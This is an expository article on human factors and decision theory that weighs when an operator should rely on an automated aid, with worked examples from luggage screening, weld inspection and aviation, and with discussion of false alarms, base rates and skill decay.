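# Rational use of automated aids: weighing an aid's expected gains and losses against one's own performance

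## What it means to use an automated aid rationally

An automated aid is a machine or program that makes judgements or performs tasks that a person could also handle. Examples include autopilots, collision warnings in cars, and software that looks for explosives in X-ray images of luggage. The operator is the person who decides whether and how to use the aid. Both the aid and the operator can be wrong, so the operator has to choose between relying on the aid and relying on their own judgement. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long observed operators making this choice. They use a standard from decision theory to judge whether the choice is good or bad.

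A screener at an airport checkpoint must decide whether to let each bag through, with help from a detection system that draws a red frame around any part of the image that might contain explosive material. Suppose the system draws no frame on a bag, but the screener sees a suspicious dense block behind a laptop. Current machines catch 75 to 90% of explosives and raise an alarm on 6 to 20% of the bags that contain none, according to Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. The missing frame is therefore some evidence that the bag is safe, but the system sometimes misses explosives.

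In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues wrote that a rational decision maker relies on an aid when doing so will "maximize gains and/or minimize losses", and ignores it when ignoring it will do that. The decision maker compares the expected value of the two options (the sum of an option's possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability) and picks the better one. This standard does not include trust or any view about whether humans ought to stay in charge.

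The terms used with this standard are slightly older and come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described four ways people deal with automation. Use means that the operator voluntarily turns the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it. Operators therefore don't choose abuse, although Parasuraman and Riley add that it can lead them to both misuse and disuse.

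"Over" and "under" need a reference point, which in the 2001 norm is the option with the better expected outcome. An operator commits disuse by ignoring the aid when relying on it is the better option, and misuse by following the aid when the operator's own judgement is better. On this reading, misuse and disuse are the same mistake, taking the worse of two options, and differ only in which option the operator took.

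In this sense, which differs from the everyday one, an operator who follows a far superior aid every time is not overrelying on it. Whether someone should follow an aid also depends on their own accuracy. If all errors are equally serious and nothing else is known about the case, a novice who is right 65% of the time should follow an aid that is right 75% of the time, but an expert who is right 90% of the time should not.

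Other writers use "misuse" and "disuse" more loosely. *Trust in automation*, a wide-ranging review by Lee and See, describes misuse as the failures that occur when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse as those that occur when people reject its capabilities. Its example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Its example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit. These cases are suggestive, but under the expected-value standard they do not establish misuse or disuse by themselves. The grounding shows that the crew's reliance turned out badly, but whether it was misuse depends on how likely a fault was, what the crew could have known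 about it, and how much time and effort checking would have taken.

Luck affects how a decision turns out, so the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the decision was rational. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. The experimenters told them that both kinds of error were equally serious. A program called the contrast detector also gave an answer for each slide, and it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Suppose a student in the 90% group would be right on 75% of the slides alone and can't tell which slides the detector gets wrong. The student would get about 180 slides right by always following the detector and about 150 by ignoring it.

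A student who follows the detector will be wrong on about twenty slides because the detector was wrong. Following it was still a good decision on those slides, since nothing the student knew at the time distinguished them from the other 180. Overruling the detector on a hunch is a bad decision even when the student turns out to be right.

The proviso about having no way of telling matters a lot, though. Somebody who plainly saw the soldier's helmet has information about that slide which the 90% average leaves out, and for that slide the better option may well be their own eyes. (Dzindolet and colleagues themselves measured misuse by how often participants erred when the detector had erred, which is a measure of outcomes, and researchers have since disputed how misuse ought to be measured.)

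### Three decisions that "use" covers

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, define their subject as choices between relying on automation and using a manual, or less technologically advanced, means of control. When the choice arises depends on how much the machine does before a person gets involved. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, reprints a ten-step scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. In between, the computer may suggest one course of action, carry out its suggestion if the human approves, allow a limited time for a veto, or act first and inform the human afterwards.

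An operator, or the operator's employer, may have to decide whether to hand the whole task to the aid. Some airports could do this with alarms. Under what screeners call automated decision, every bag that triggers the system's alarm goes straight to a second checkpoint for a hand search or a trace test, and the first screener has no say. One decision, made in advance, covers thousands of bags, so the relevant comparison is between the average results with and without the handover.

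At other airports, the screener inspects the area framed by each alarm and judges whether it really shows a threat. The screener must decide how much weight to give the aid's answer on that bag, relative to what they see in the image. An aid that performs worse than the operator overall can still be worth considering, because it may detect things the operator misses.

An airport's choice between the two arrangements can affect what gets through. Huegli and colleagues ran a simulated screening task with 112 professional screeners, 99 of whom were in the final sample. Screeners missed more knives when the explosives detection system framed a harmless area elsewhere in the same bag. The researchers suggest automated decision, or clear instructions to screeners, as a remedy. They infer this from the harm they found. Screeners in all three groups resolved the alarms on screen themselves, so the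 experiment did not test automated decision.

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had a different decision to make. Their aid was already running and did not require their approval, so the decision left to them was how often to check it. Each check takes attention from other work, but longer gaps between checks give a fault more time to do damage, so an operator can check too often as well as too rarely.

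Lee and See note that it is a simplification to treat reliance as either engaging or disengaging an aid, and that reliance on complex systems with many modes is often a matter of degree. The norm applies in the same way to deciding how much weight to give an aid or how often to check it, except that there are more than two options to compare.

### How good is the aid?

To apply the norm, an operator needs to know how well the aid performs, and "it is right 91% of the time" is a poor summary of that. The usual tools come from signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for receivers that pick radio signals out of noise. The same measures describe a human, a machine, or the two working together, which *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) notes as an advantage.

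The theory assumes that the event of interest is either present or absent and that the detector answers either yes or no, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below come from the simulated explosives system in the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, over 534 test images. "No explosive" includes bags that held a gun or a knife.

| | Explosive present (64 bags) | No explosive (470 bags) |
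|---|---|---|
| Aid raises an alarm | Hit: 48 | False alarm: 32 |
| Aid raises no alarm | Miss: 16 | Correct rejection: 438 |

The hit rate is the share of explosives that set off an alarm, 48 out of 64, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of bags without explosives that set off an alarm, 32 out of 470, or about 7%. These two rates determine the other two, because an explosive that doesn't set off an alarm is a miss, and a harmless bag that doesn't set one off is a correct rejection.

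Reliability is the share of all cases in which the aid is correct. Here that is 486 out of 534, or 91%, only slightly more than the 470 bags, or 88%, on which an aid that never raised an alarm would have been correct. Such an aid would do this well because the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs, was low. Only 12% of the bags contained explosives.

When a frame appears or fails to appear, the screener wants to know the predictive value of that verdict, which is the probability that it is correct given the base rate. In the table, 48 of the 80 alarms were true, so an alarm has a predictive value of 60%. Of the 454 "clear" verdicts, 438 were true, so a "clear" verdict has a predictive value of 96%.

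Two further quantities, sensitivity and the cutoff, describe the detector itself. Suppose the machine gives each bag a score for the strength of the evidence that it contains explosives. Bags with explosives tend to score higher than bags without, but the two groups' scores overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The cutoff is the score above which the machine raises an alarm. A better sensor raises d′. Moving the cutoff trades misses against false alarms without changing d′.

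If both groups of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the system in the table has a d′ of about 2.2. Lowering its cutoff until it catches 90% of explosives would raise its false alarm rate to about 19%. Both settings lie within the range that Huegli and colleagues report for real machines. At the lower cutoff, the system would find nine or ten more of the 64 explosives but raise some 57 extra false alarms, and its overall reliability would fall from 91% to about 82%. Most people would accept that trade-off at an airport, but an operator or buyer who looked only for the most reliable system would reject it.

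All of this assumes a sharp line between an event and its absence, but Parasuraman and colleagues argue that real events often lack one. Under US rules, two aircraft in low-altitude cruise are in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. A controller handling many climbing and descending planes may think a separation of 8 miles already requires action, while 6 miles may cause no concern in level flight. An alert at 8 miles is then a false alarm under the rule but a useful warning to the controller, so the aid's measured reliability depends on whether the rule or the controller's judgment defines a conflict.

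### Why most alarms for rare events are false

In the experiment, 12% of the bags contained explosives, which are far rarer in real cabin luggage. If one bag in 10,000 contained a bomb, which is a generous assumption, a million bags would include 100 bombs. With a hit rate of 75%, the same system would find 75 of them. With a false alarm rate of 7%, it would also raise an alarm for about 70,000 of the 999,900 harmless bags, so roughly one alarm in 930 would be true.

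The machine has not got any worse. It is correct on 93% of the bags, a shade more than before, while the predictive value of its alarms has dropped from 60% to about 0.1%. With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate, the calculation is

predictive value of an alarm = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

and when b is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. A much better detector helps less than one might hope. With a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, about one alarm in a hundred would be true. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, the false alarm rate would have to drop below about one in 10,000, roughly the base rate itself.

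The "clear" verdict from the start of the section is reassuring mostly because bombs are rare. Of the 930,000 or so bags that the original system passes, 25 contain a bomb, or about one in 37,000. The chance was already only one in 10,000 before the scan, so the verdict cuts the risk by a factor of less than four. A screener with a definite reason to worry about the block behind the laptop should not let the verdict outweigh that reason just because such verdicts are nearly always correct.

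This problem affects many kinds of alarms. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low predictive value, because dangerous conditions are usually so improbable, and that operators therefore respond to warnings slowly or not at all. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, noted that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of collision alarms in cars will be true. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* cites a facial-recognition system in Wales that flagged 2,470 people as potential criminals and was wrong about 2,297 of them, so only 7% of its alarms were true. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and attribute many of them to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms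 and omissions without considering the base rate.

A low predictive value does not by itself make it rational to ignore an alarm. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with simulated systems of varying quality. When the false alarm rate was 20% and the predictive value of an alarm was 0.3, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on targets that were hard to see. Seven in ten alarms were false, so a screener who bets on the likelier answer will dismiss any alarm they cannot resolve by looking. But rational use depends on expected gains and losses, and betting on the likelier answer is rational only when both errors are equally harmful. At a checkpoint, a needless search takes a few minutes while a missed bomb may destroy an aircraft, so it is very hard to defend waving through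 a bag that has a three in ten chance of containing a bomb.

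## Comparing the aid's expected losses with one's own

Whether an operator should hand a whole task to an aid depends on how often each makes errors and how much loss those errors cause.

Designers long made this decision without such figures. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three traditional approaches: give each function to whichever is better at it, human or machine; automate everything the technology allows and leave operators the rest; or choose whichever is cheaper. The best-known guide for the first approach was a list that Fitts edited in 1951. According to the list, people are better at improvisation and inductive reasoning, and machines are better at speed and repetitive work. Critics objected that it was too general and contained no quantities.

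Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a quantitative criterion for failure-detection tasks. It requires the miss and false alarm probabilities of both the human and the automation, the gains and losses from correct and incorrect decisions, and the base rate of failures. The criterion follows from these inputs in a few steps of ordinary expected-value reasoning.

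### From error rates to a choice

Let p be the base rate. Let Lm be what a miss costs relative to catching the failure, and Lf what a false alarm costs relative to correctly staying silent. Measuring each error against the correct response means that the benefits of being right are already in the sum. Whoever does the task, the expected loss per case is

p × miss rate × Lm + (1 − p) × false alarm rate × Lf

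The aid is the better choice when its expected loss is lower than the operator's. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

p × (operator's miss rate − aid's miss rate) × Lm > (1 − p) × (aid's false alarm rate − operator's false alarm rate) × Lf

The left side is the loss avoided through fewer misses, and the right side is the loss added by extra false alarms. If the aid makes fewer errors of both kinds, using it is the better choice, however large the loss from each kind of error. The sizes of these losses and the base rate matter only when either the person or the aid misses less and the other raises fewer false alarms.

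Suppose an operator misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal cases, while the aid misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm on 6% of normal cases. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases at two base rates.

| Per 10,000 cases | Operator, p = 0.01 | Aid, p = 0.01 | Operator, p = 0.1 | Aid, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 20 | 5 | 200 | 50 |
| False alarms | 198 | 594 | 180 | 540 |
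| Correct overall | 97.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 94.1% |

At the lower base rate, handing the task to the aid avoids 15 misses but adds 396 false alarms, so the aid is the better choice if the loss from a miss is more than 26.4 (396/15) times the loss from a false alarm. At the higher base rate, handing it over avoids 150 misses and adds 360 false alarms, which lowers the threshold to 2.4. The operator is right more often than the aid at both base rates, but if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, keeping the task at p = 0.01 has about twice the expected loss of handing it over.

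Part of the difference between the operator and the aid is in caution, not ability. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best cutoff for any detector depends on the base rate, the detector's sensitivity and how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. If the usual bell curves apply, the operator in the example has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9 and the aid about 3.2. At p = 0.01, the operator's cutoff would be best if a miss were 17 times as bad as a false alarm, and the aid's if it were about 114 times as bad. If the aid's owner raised its cutoff until it gave 2% false alarms, it would miss about 13% of failures. It would then match the operator on false alarms and miss fewer failures, so the comparison would not depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A buyer who can adjust the cutoff should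 do that before comparing the aid with the staff.

### The cost of an error depends on what the aid does next

The same error by an aid can be a nuisance or a danger. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) considers a car whose computer judges that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and that the driver has not reacted. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer is right about both the vehicle ahead and the driver, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so it prevents at least as many accidents.

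Both designs intervene wrongly equally often, because they rely on the same judgement. But an unnecessary warning annoys the driver and may teach them to distrust the system, while unnecessary emergency braking may get the car hit from behind. Let h be the probability that the computer intervenes when it should, f the probability that it intervenes when it should not, and r the share of warnings that the driver heeds in time. If p is now the probability that a driver who isn't braking is in danger, automatic braking is the better design when

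p × h × (1 − r) × Lm > (1 − p) × f × (cost of wrong braking − cost of a wrong warning)

The case for automatic braking is weaker when drivers are alert, because r is then close to 1. The computer could intervene wrongly less often if it waited for more information, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a later warning leaves the driver less time to act. Waiting therefore harms a warning system more than an automatic braking system.

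The better choice can even change during a single task. Inagaki analysed how to respond to an engine-failure alert during take-off. Under the standard rule, the pilot aborts the take-off below a critical speed called V1; above it, the pilot continues and then makes an emergency landing. The crew has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what happened, decide and start to act. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki compared the expected losses given an alert and concluded that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

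The usual alert reports an engine failure and leaves the pilot to infer whether that means "go" or "abort". In experiments in 1999, Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested whether a better display could remove the need to transfer authority between pilot and computer. Improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as allowing that transfer.

### Effort and time

Doing a task oneself takes effort and time on every case, not only on those with errors. Including these losses means adding the operator's loss per case minus the aid's loss per case to the left side of the criterion. The aid's loss here comes from running it, setting it up and supervising it, and can be large enough to make the aid not worth using. Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, observed in 1988 that someone with the resources to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

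Saving effort can justify using an aid that misses more failures and raises more false alarms than the operator. Suppose the operator is as before, failures occur in 1% of cases, and the aid misses 25% of them and has a false alarm rate of 3%. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, relying on the aid adds an expected loss equivalent to about 0.035 false alarms per case, or 21 seconds if each false alarm wastes ten minutes. An operator who would spend a minute on each case should use the aid, provided that a minute saved is worth as much as a minute lost to a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the extra loss is about five minutes per case, and the operator should do the work.

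The operator's workload also affects their error rates. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) models an automated system that classifies a batch of cases and can refer some of them to a person. Each referral adds a fixed loss, and the person's hit and false alarm rates depend on how many cases they receive. One more referral can therefore make the person less accurate on all the others. Comparing the person with the system one case at a time would not account for this effect.

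Some experimental evidence supports making the choice depend on workload. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cites a study by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single process better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. An operator may therefore be right to refuse an aid when they have nothing else to do and to accept the same aid on a busy shift.

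The aid that saves the most time can also differ from the one that saves the most effort. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear plant. As Inagaki reports, the expected completion time was shortest when the computer acted automatically unless the operator vetoed it within a limited time. The operator's mental workload was lowest when the computer acted and then informed them. There would be reason to prefer the first design when the procedure must be finished quickly, and the second when the operator is close to overload.

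### Uncertain numbers

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but rough estimates are often enough. If the base rate in the first example is between 1% and 10%, the threshold is between 26.4 and 2.4. Someone confident that a miss is at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm can hand the task over to the aid without knowing the base rate more precisely.

Uncertainty about a single error rate doesn't change the method either. If the aid's miss rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the operator can use 5%, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the miss rate. Using the average fails when the uncertain quantities are correlated. Suppose that on nine days out of ten, 0.5% of cases are failures and the aid misses 2% of them. On the tenth day, when conditions are bad, 5.5% of cases are failures and the aid misses 32% of them. Averaged over days, the base rate is 1% and the aid's miss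 rate is 5%, as before. But more than half of all failures happen on the bad days, so the aid misses 18.5% of all failures. If the operator still misses 20% on both kinds of day, handing over to the aid saves 1.5 misses per 10,000 cases instead of 15, and the threshold rises from 26.4 to 264.

Testing on the right cases would avoid this mistake, but failures are often too rare to provide enough of those cases. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest planting known errors among verified cases and scoring both people and the aid on them all. The tests still need to be large. At the error rates in their illustration, 100 cases with errors and 100 without give an estimate of d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. The operator and aid in the example above differ by only 0.3, so a test of that size could easily rank them in the wrong order.

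### Rare catastrophes and other criteria

With one failure in a million cases, the same error rates give a threshold of about 267,000. A bad enough accident could exceed that, but the answer would depend on a tiny probability and an enormous loss, both usually estimated from little data. If the true base rate is ten times higher, the threshold is about ten times lower.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One criterion in decision theory is to minimise the worst possible loss. This doesn't help on a single case, because either the operator or the aid might miss a failure, so the worst outcome is the same. A decision maker can still use the rule by treating the base rate of failures as unknown and preparing for the least favourable one. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If every case were a failure, the expected loss per case would be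 equivalent to 2 false alarms for the operator and 0.5 for the aid. If no case were a failure, the losses would be 0.02 for the operator and 0.06 for the aid. The aid has the smaller worst-case expected loss, so a decision maker using this rule picks the aid.

Using the aid to guard against the worst base rate is a poor choice if failures occur in 1% of cases, because the aid's expected loss is then about 60% higher than the operator's. Preparing for the worst makes sense for someone who has no idea how common failures are, but it ignores any good evidence about the base rate.

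Another option is to set a minimum standard. If a regulator requires that at least 90% of failures be caught, the aid in the example qualifies at 95% and the operator, at 80%, does not. Gan and Gan examine such a standard for periods when an automated checker is unavailable, and note that applying it doesn't require estimating how likely or how long the interruptions are. But somebody still has to choose the standard, and a strict one may cost far more than the harm it prevents.

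Comparing the operator with the aid can also leave out the option of not running the process. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she says a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes nobody should build the plant.

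### How sensible handovers wear away skill

The criterion uses the operator's present error rates, but handing the task to the aid can change them. Bainbridge observed that experienced process operators change a setting with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones make the process swing back and forth around its target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has long been watching an automated process may no longer be skilled at controlling it. Operators also find it harder to recall how the plant behaves when they seldom use that knowledge, and they acquire it only through use and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack.

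The comparison favours the aid more each time someone repeats it, because an operator who hands over work gets less practice and makes more errors. Each decision to hand over more may be correct on the figures available at the time. The loss appears when the aid fails and the operator has to take over. By then something has probably gone wrong with the process too, and Bainbridge argues that the operator needs to be more skilled than average.

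Considering a longer period can change the answer. In the first example, the base rate is 1%, a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and handing a case to the aid reduces the expected loss by the equivalent of about 0.11 false alarms. If the aid is out of service for 2% of cases, and an operator who has stopped practising misses 60% of failures instead of 20%, the lost skill adds 0.8 misses per 10,000 cases, a loss equivalent to 80 false alarms. If doing 5% of the cases by hand is enough to keep the skill, the practice adds a loss equivalent to only about 55 false alarms over the same 10,000 cases.

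Handing over any one of those practice cases to the aid would still look like a gain, because a single case makes almost no difference to the operator's skill, but handing over all of them produces a loss. The operator should therefore choose a policy for the whole run of cases and count practice as part of its value. Letting the skill decline may still be the better policy. If outages were half as common in this example, the practice would cause greater losses than it prevented.

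Gan and Gan model an organisation that knows its staff will lose skill and bears the full harm of undetected errors. It chooses how much practice and training to pay for to minimise its total expected cost. In their model, a better automated checker makes human skill less useful while the checker works, so the organisation maintains less of it. The table gives their simulation results after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time.

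| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker is nearly helpless when the checker first fails, but it has not miscalculated. Averaged over working and interrupted periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. Loss of skill therefore does not by itself prove that people have delegated too much to the aid. It shows a mistake only if the decision makers left that loss out of their calculation or underestimated how often, or how badly, the aid would fail.

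The simulated organisation starts retraining as soon as the checker fails, but training takes time to help. In Gan and Gan's example, a skill fades by 10% per period and training takes four periods to work, so staff must begin with about 37% more skill than required to stay above the required level until then. Guaranteeing that people catch at least half of all errors during any interruption would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker, and nothing to the costs of the others. A cheaper emergency measure is to lower the cutoff for flagging an error. If that organisation's staff accept false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption rather than 21.5%, with no extra skill.

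These percentages come from a model, and the evidence from actual workplaces is more limited. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. After several centres introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A loss of skill could explain the fall, but the study was observational, and changes in effort or in the mix of patients might account for some of it.

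Evidence from aviation also largely fits Bainbridge's account. In another study that Gan and Gan cite, recent flight practice predicted how well 126 airline pilots performed a manual approach better than total flying experience did. But simulator tests suggest that pilots who rely on automation keep their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, so practice at the controls may not be enough.

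Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else giving them time on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Nuclear regulators in the United States already require some practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep active status.

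### Whose losses count

The norm of maximising gains and minimising losses does not specify whose gains and losses to count. At work, the operator makes the effort, the employer pays for false alarms, and the public may suffer most of the harm from a miss.

These differences can reverse the choice even when everyone agrees on the error rates. Suppose an employer bears all the harm from a false alarm but only 30% of the harm from a miss. In the first example, the aid is worthwhile for this employer only if a miss does more than 88 times as much total harm as a false alarm (26.4 / 0.3 = 88). When everyone's losses count, the threshold is 26.4. Between these thresholds, a self-interested employer will keep the operator even though the aid would be better overall.

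The share of the harm an organisation bears also affects how much skill it preserves. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. Liability could correct that incentive, but it would not guarantee any particular minimum level of skill, because an organisation that pays for all the harm may still find it cheapest to keep little skill in reserve.

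Operators also have their own interests. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. If the automation ran the process better, this was disuse from the employer's point of view. But the operators may have gained practice, and relief from a job that Bainbridge describes as boring but very responsible. Anyone who calls them irrational should first say whether they are counting the employer's losses or the operators'.

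Designers make some of these choices for every user when they set an aid's threshold. Inagaki and Sheridan note that engineers tend to be conservative, accepting more false alarms than misses, and that no single alarm threshold will satisfy all drivers, because drivers differ in skill and in how they perceive risk. The choice also affects other road users, such as someone following a car that brakes for no reason.

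The law can rule out an option regardless of its expected losses. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that if this means a human must always be in control, automatic emergency braking is not allowed, even though it prevents accidents that a warning would not.

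## Combining the aid's judgement with one's own

An operator who sees both the aid's answer and the evidence can use both judgements instead of relying on the same one in every case. Under the best-decides rule, the operator finds out whether they or the aid is more accurate overall and always follows that one. This discards all the information in the less accurate judgement, even though the two are rarely wrong on exactly the same cases.

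In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) consider a decision maker who is right 60% of the time and an aid that is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 88% of cases. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore be right 18 percentage points more often than someone using the best-decides rule.

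Operators can't always tell whether an aid's advice is right, and an operator who can't tell at all may do worse than either the operator or the aid would alone. Lehner and colleagues suppose that a decision maker considers each piece of advice, accepts half of it regardless of whether it is right, and solves the remaining problems unaided. Considering the advice takes time, so the decision maker's accuracy on those problems drops to 40%, and overall accuracy is 55%. A decision maker who accepts 70% of the correct advice and only 30% of the wrong advice is right 66% of the time, which is still worse than always following the aid. On these figures, the decision maker would have to accept about 78% of the correct advice and reject about 78% of the wrong advice to match the aid.

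Knowing which problems one is likely to get wrong can work better. Suppose the decision maker can predict with 70% accuracy, before spending any time on a problem, whether they would solve it. If they work alone when they expect to succeed and follow the aid otherwise, they are right 74% of the time, which is more often than either they or the aid would be alone.

### Moving the cutoff after each answer

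People who look for faint signs in images often have some of this self-knowledge, because some cases look clear to them and others marginal. Robinson and Sorkin built a model on this in 1985. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports that it has become the most common account of how people use aids that answer yes or no. In the model, the operator always looks at the evidence, but moves their cutoff for reporting the event, requiring less evidence after the aid answers "yes" and more after it answers "no".

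Suppose an inspector examines X-ray images of a suspect batch of welds, half of which are cracked. The inspector has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and, working alone, is right about 84% of the time. An aid tests the same welds with ultrasound and labels each one "crack" or "no crack". It is right on 93% of the cracked welds and 93% of the sound ones. For now, assume that a missed crack and a false alarm are equally bad, and that the inspector's errors are independent of the aid's.

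The first step is to work out how likely a crack is, given the aid's answer. Because half the welds are cracked, the probability is 93% after "crack" and 7% after "no crack".

The second step is to work out how strong the inspector's own evidence must be. The model measures its strength as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the image would be if the weld were cracked than if it were sound. The inspector should report a crack when this ratio exceeds

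(1 − p(event given the answer)) / p(event given the answer)

The threshold is 0.93/0.07, or about 13, after "no crack" and 0.07/0.93, or about 1/13, after "crack". Either way, the inspector needs contrary evidence stronger than about 13 to 1 to overrule the aid. An inspector without an aid would use a threshold of 1 and choose whichever answer the image favoured.

The third step converts the threshold into a cutoff on the inspector's scale of evidence. Dividing the natural logarithm of the threshold by d′ gives the cutoff's distance from the neutral point, which is halfway between the average sound weld and the average cracked one. Here that distance is 2.59/2, or about 1.3 standard deviations. The average sound weld is 1 standard deviation from the neutral point, so after the aid reports a crack, the inspector should call the weld sound only if it looks cleaner than the average sound weld.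 About 38% of sound welds and 1% of cracked ones look that clean.

The last step is to calculate how well the pair performs. The supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formulas:

pair's hit rate = aid's hit rate × operator's hit rate after "yes" + (1 − aid's hit rate) × operator's hit rate after "no"

pair's false alarm rate = aid's false alarm rate × operator's false alarm rate after "yes" + (1 − aid's false alarm rate) × operator's false alarm rate after "no"

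In the example, the hit rate is 0.93 × 0.989 + 0.07 × 0.385 = 94.7%, and the false alarm rate is 0.07 × 0.615 + 0.93 × 0.011 = 5.3%. The inspector and the aid together are therefore right on 94.7% of welds, compared with 93% for the aid alone and 84% for the inspector alone.

### When the best operator overrules the aid

Over 10,000 welds, an inspector who ignored the aid would disagree with it about 2,060 times and be right in only 589 of them. An inspector who followed the model would overrule the aid 371 times, correcting 269 of its 700 errors and wrongly changing 102 of its 9,300 correct answers.

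This inspector is wrong on 61.5% of the welds that the aid gets wrong and on 1.1% of those that it gets right. For this inspector and this aid, no other way of using the aid's yes-or-no answers gets more welds right, even though someone who reviewed only the aid's errors would see the inspector accept bad advice about three times in five. To correct more of those errors, the inspector would have to overrule the aid on weaker evidence, which would spoil more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

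The inspector's influence on the final answers is therefore small. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) defines the operator's share of responsibility as the fraction of the uncertainty about their final answer that remains once the aid's answer is known. The share ranges from 0 for an operator who always copies the aid to 1 for one who ignores it. The inspector's share is about 0.23. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop does not ensure that they contribute meaningfully, especially when the system is far more capable than they are.

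### Unequal losses and rare events

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the operator multiplies the threshold by the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. Suppose a missed crack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the aid reports a crack, the inspector should call the weld sound only when the evidence that it is sound is stronger than 133 to 1. If the aid reports no crack, evidence of 1.3 to 1 for a crack is enough to report one.

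Combining the inspector's judgement with the aid's helps much more here than when the losses were equal. Always following the aid gives an expected loss per weld equal to that of 0.39 false alarms. An inspector who works alone with the best cutoff for these losses does slightly better, at 0.36, despite raising so many false alarms that they are right on only 71% of welds. Together, the inspector and the aid have an expected loss of 0.16. The aid's fixed cutoff is too strict when misses are this serious, and the inspector compensates by readily reporting a crack whenever the aid has found none.

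The base rate also affects how much evidence is needed to overrule the aid. If only 10% of welds were cracked and the losses were equal, an alarm would have a predictive value of 60%, and evidence of 1.5 to 1 against a crack would be enough to overrule it. Overruling a "no crack" would take evidence of 120 to 1 in favour of a crack.

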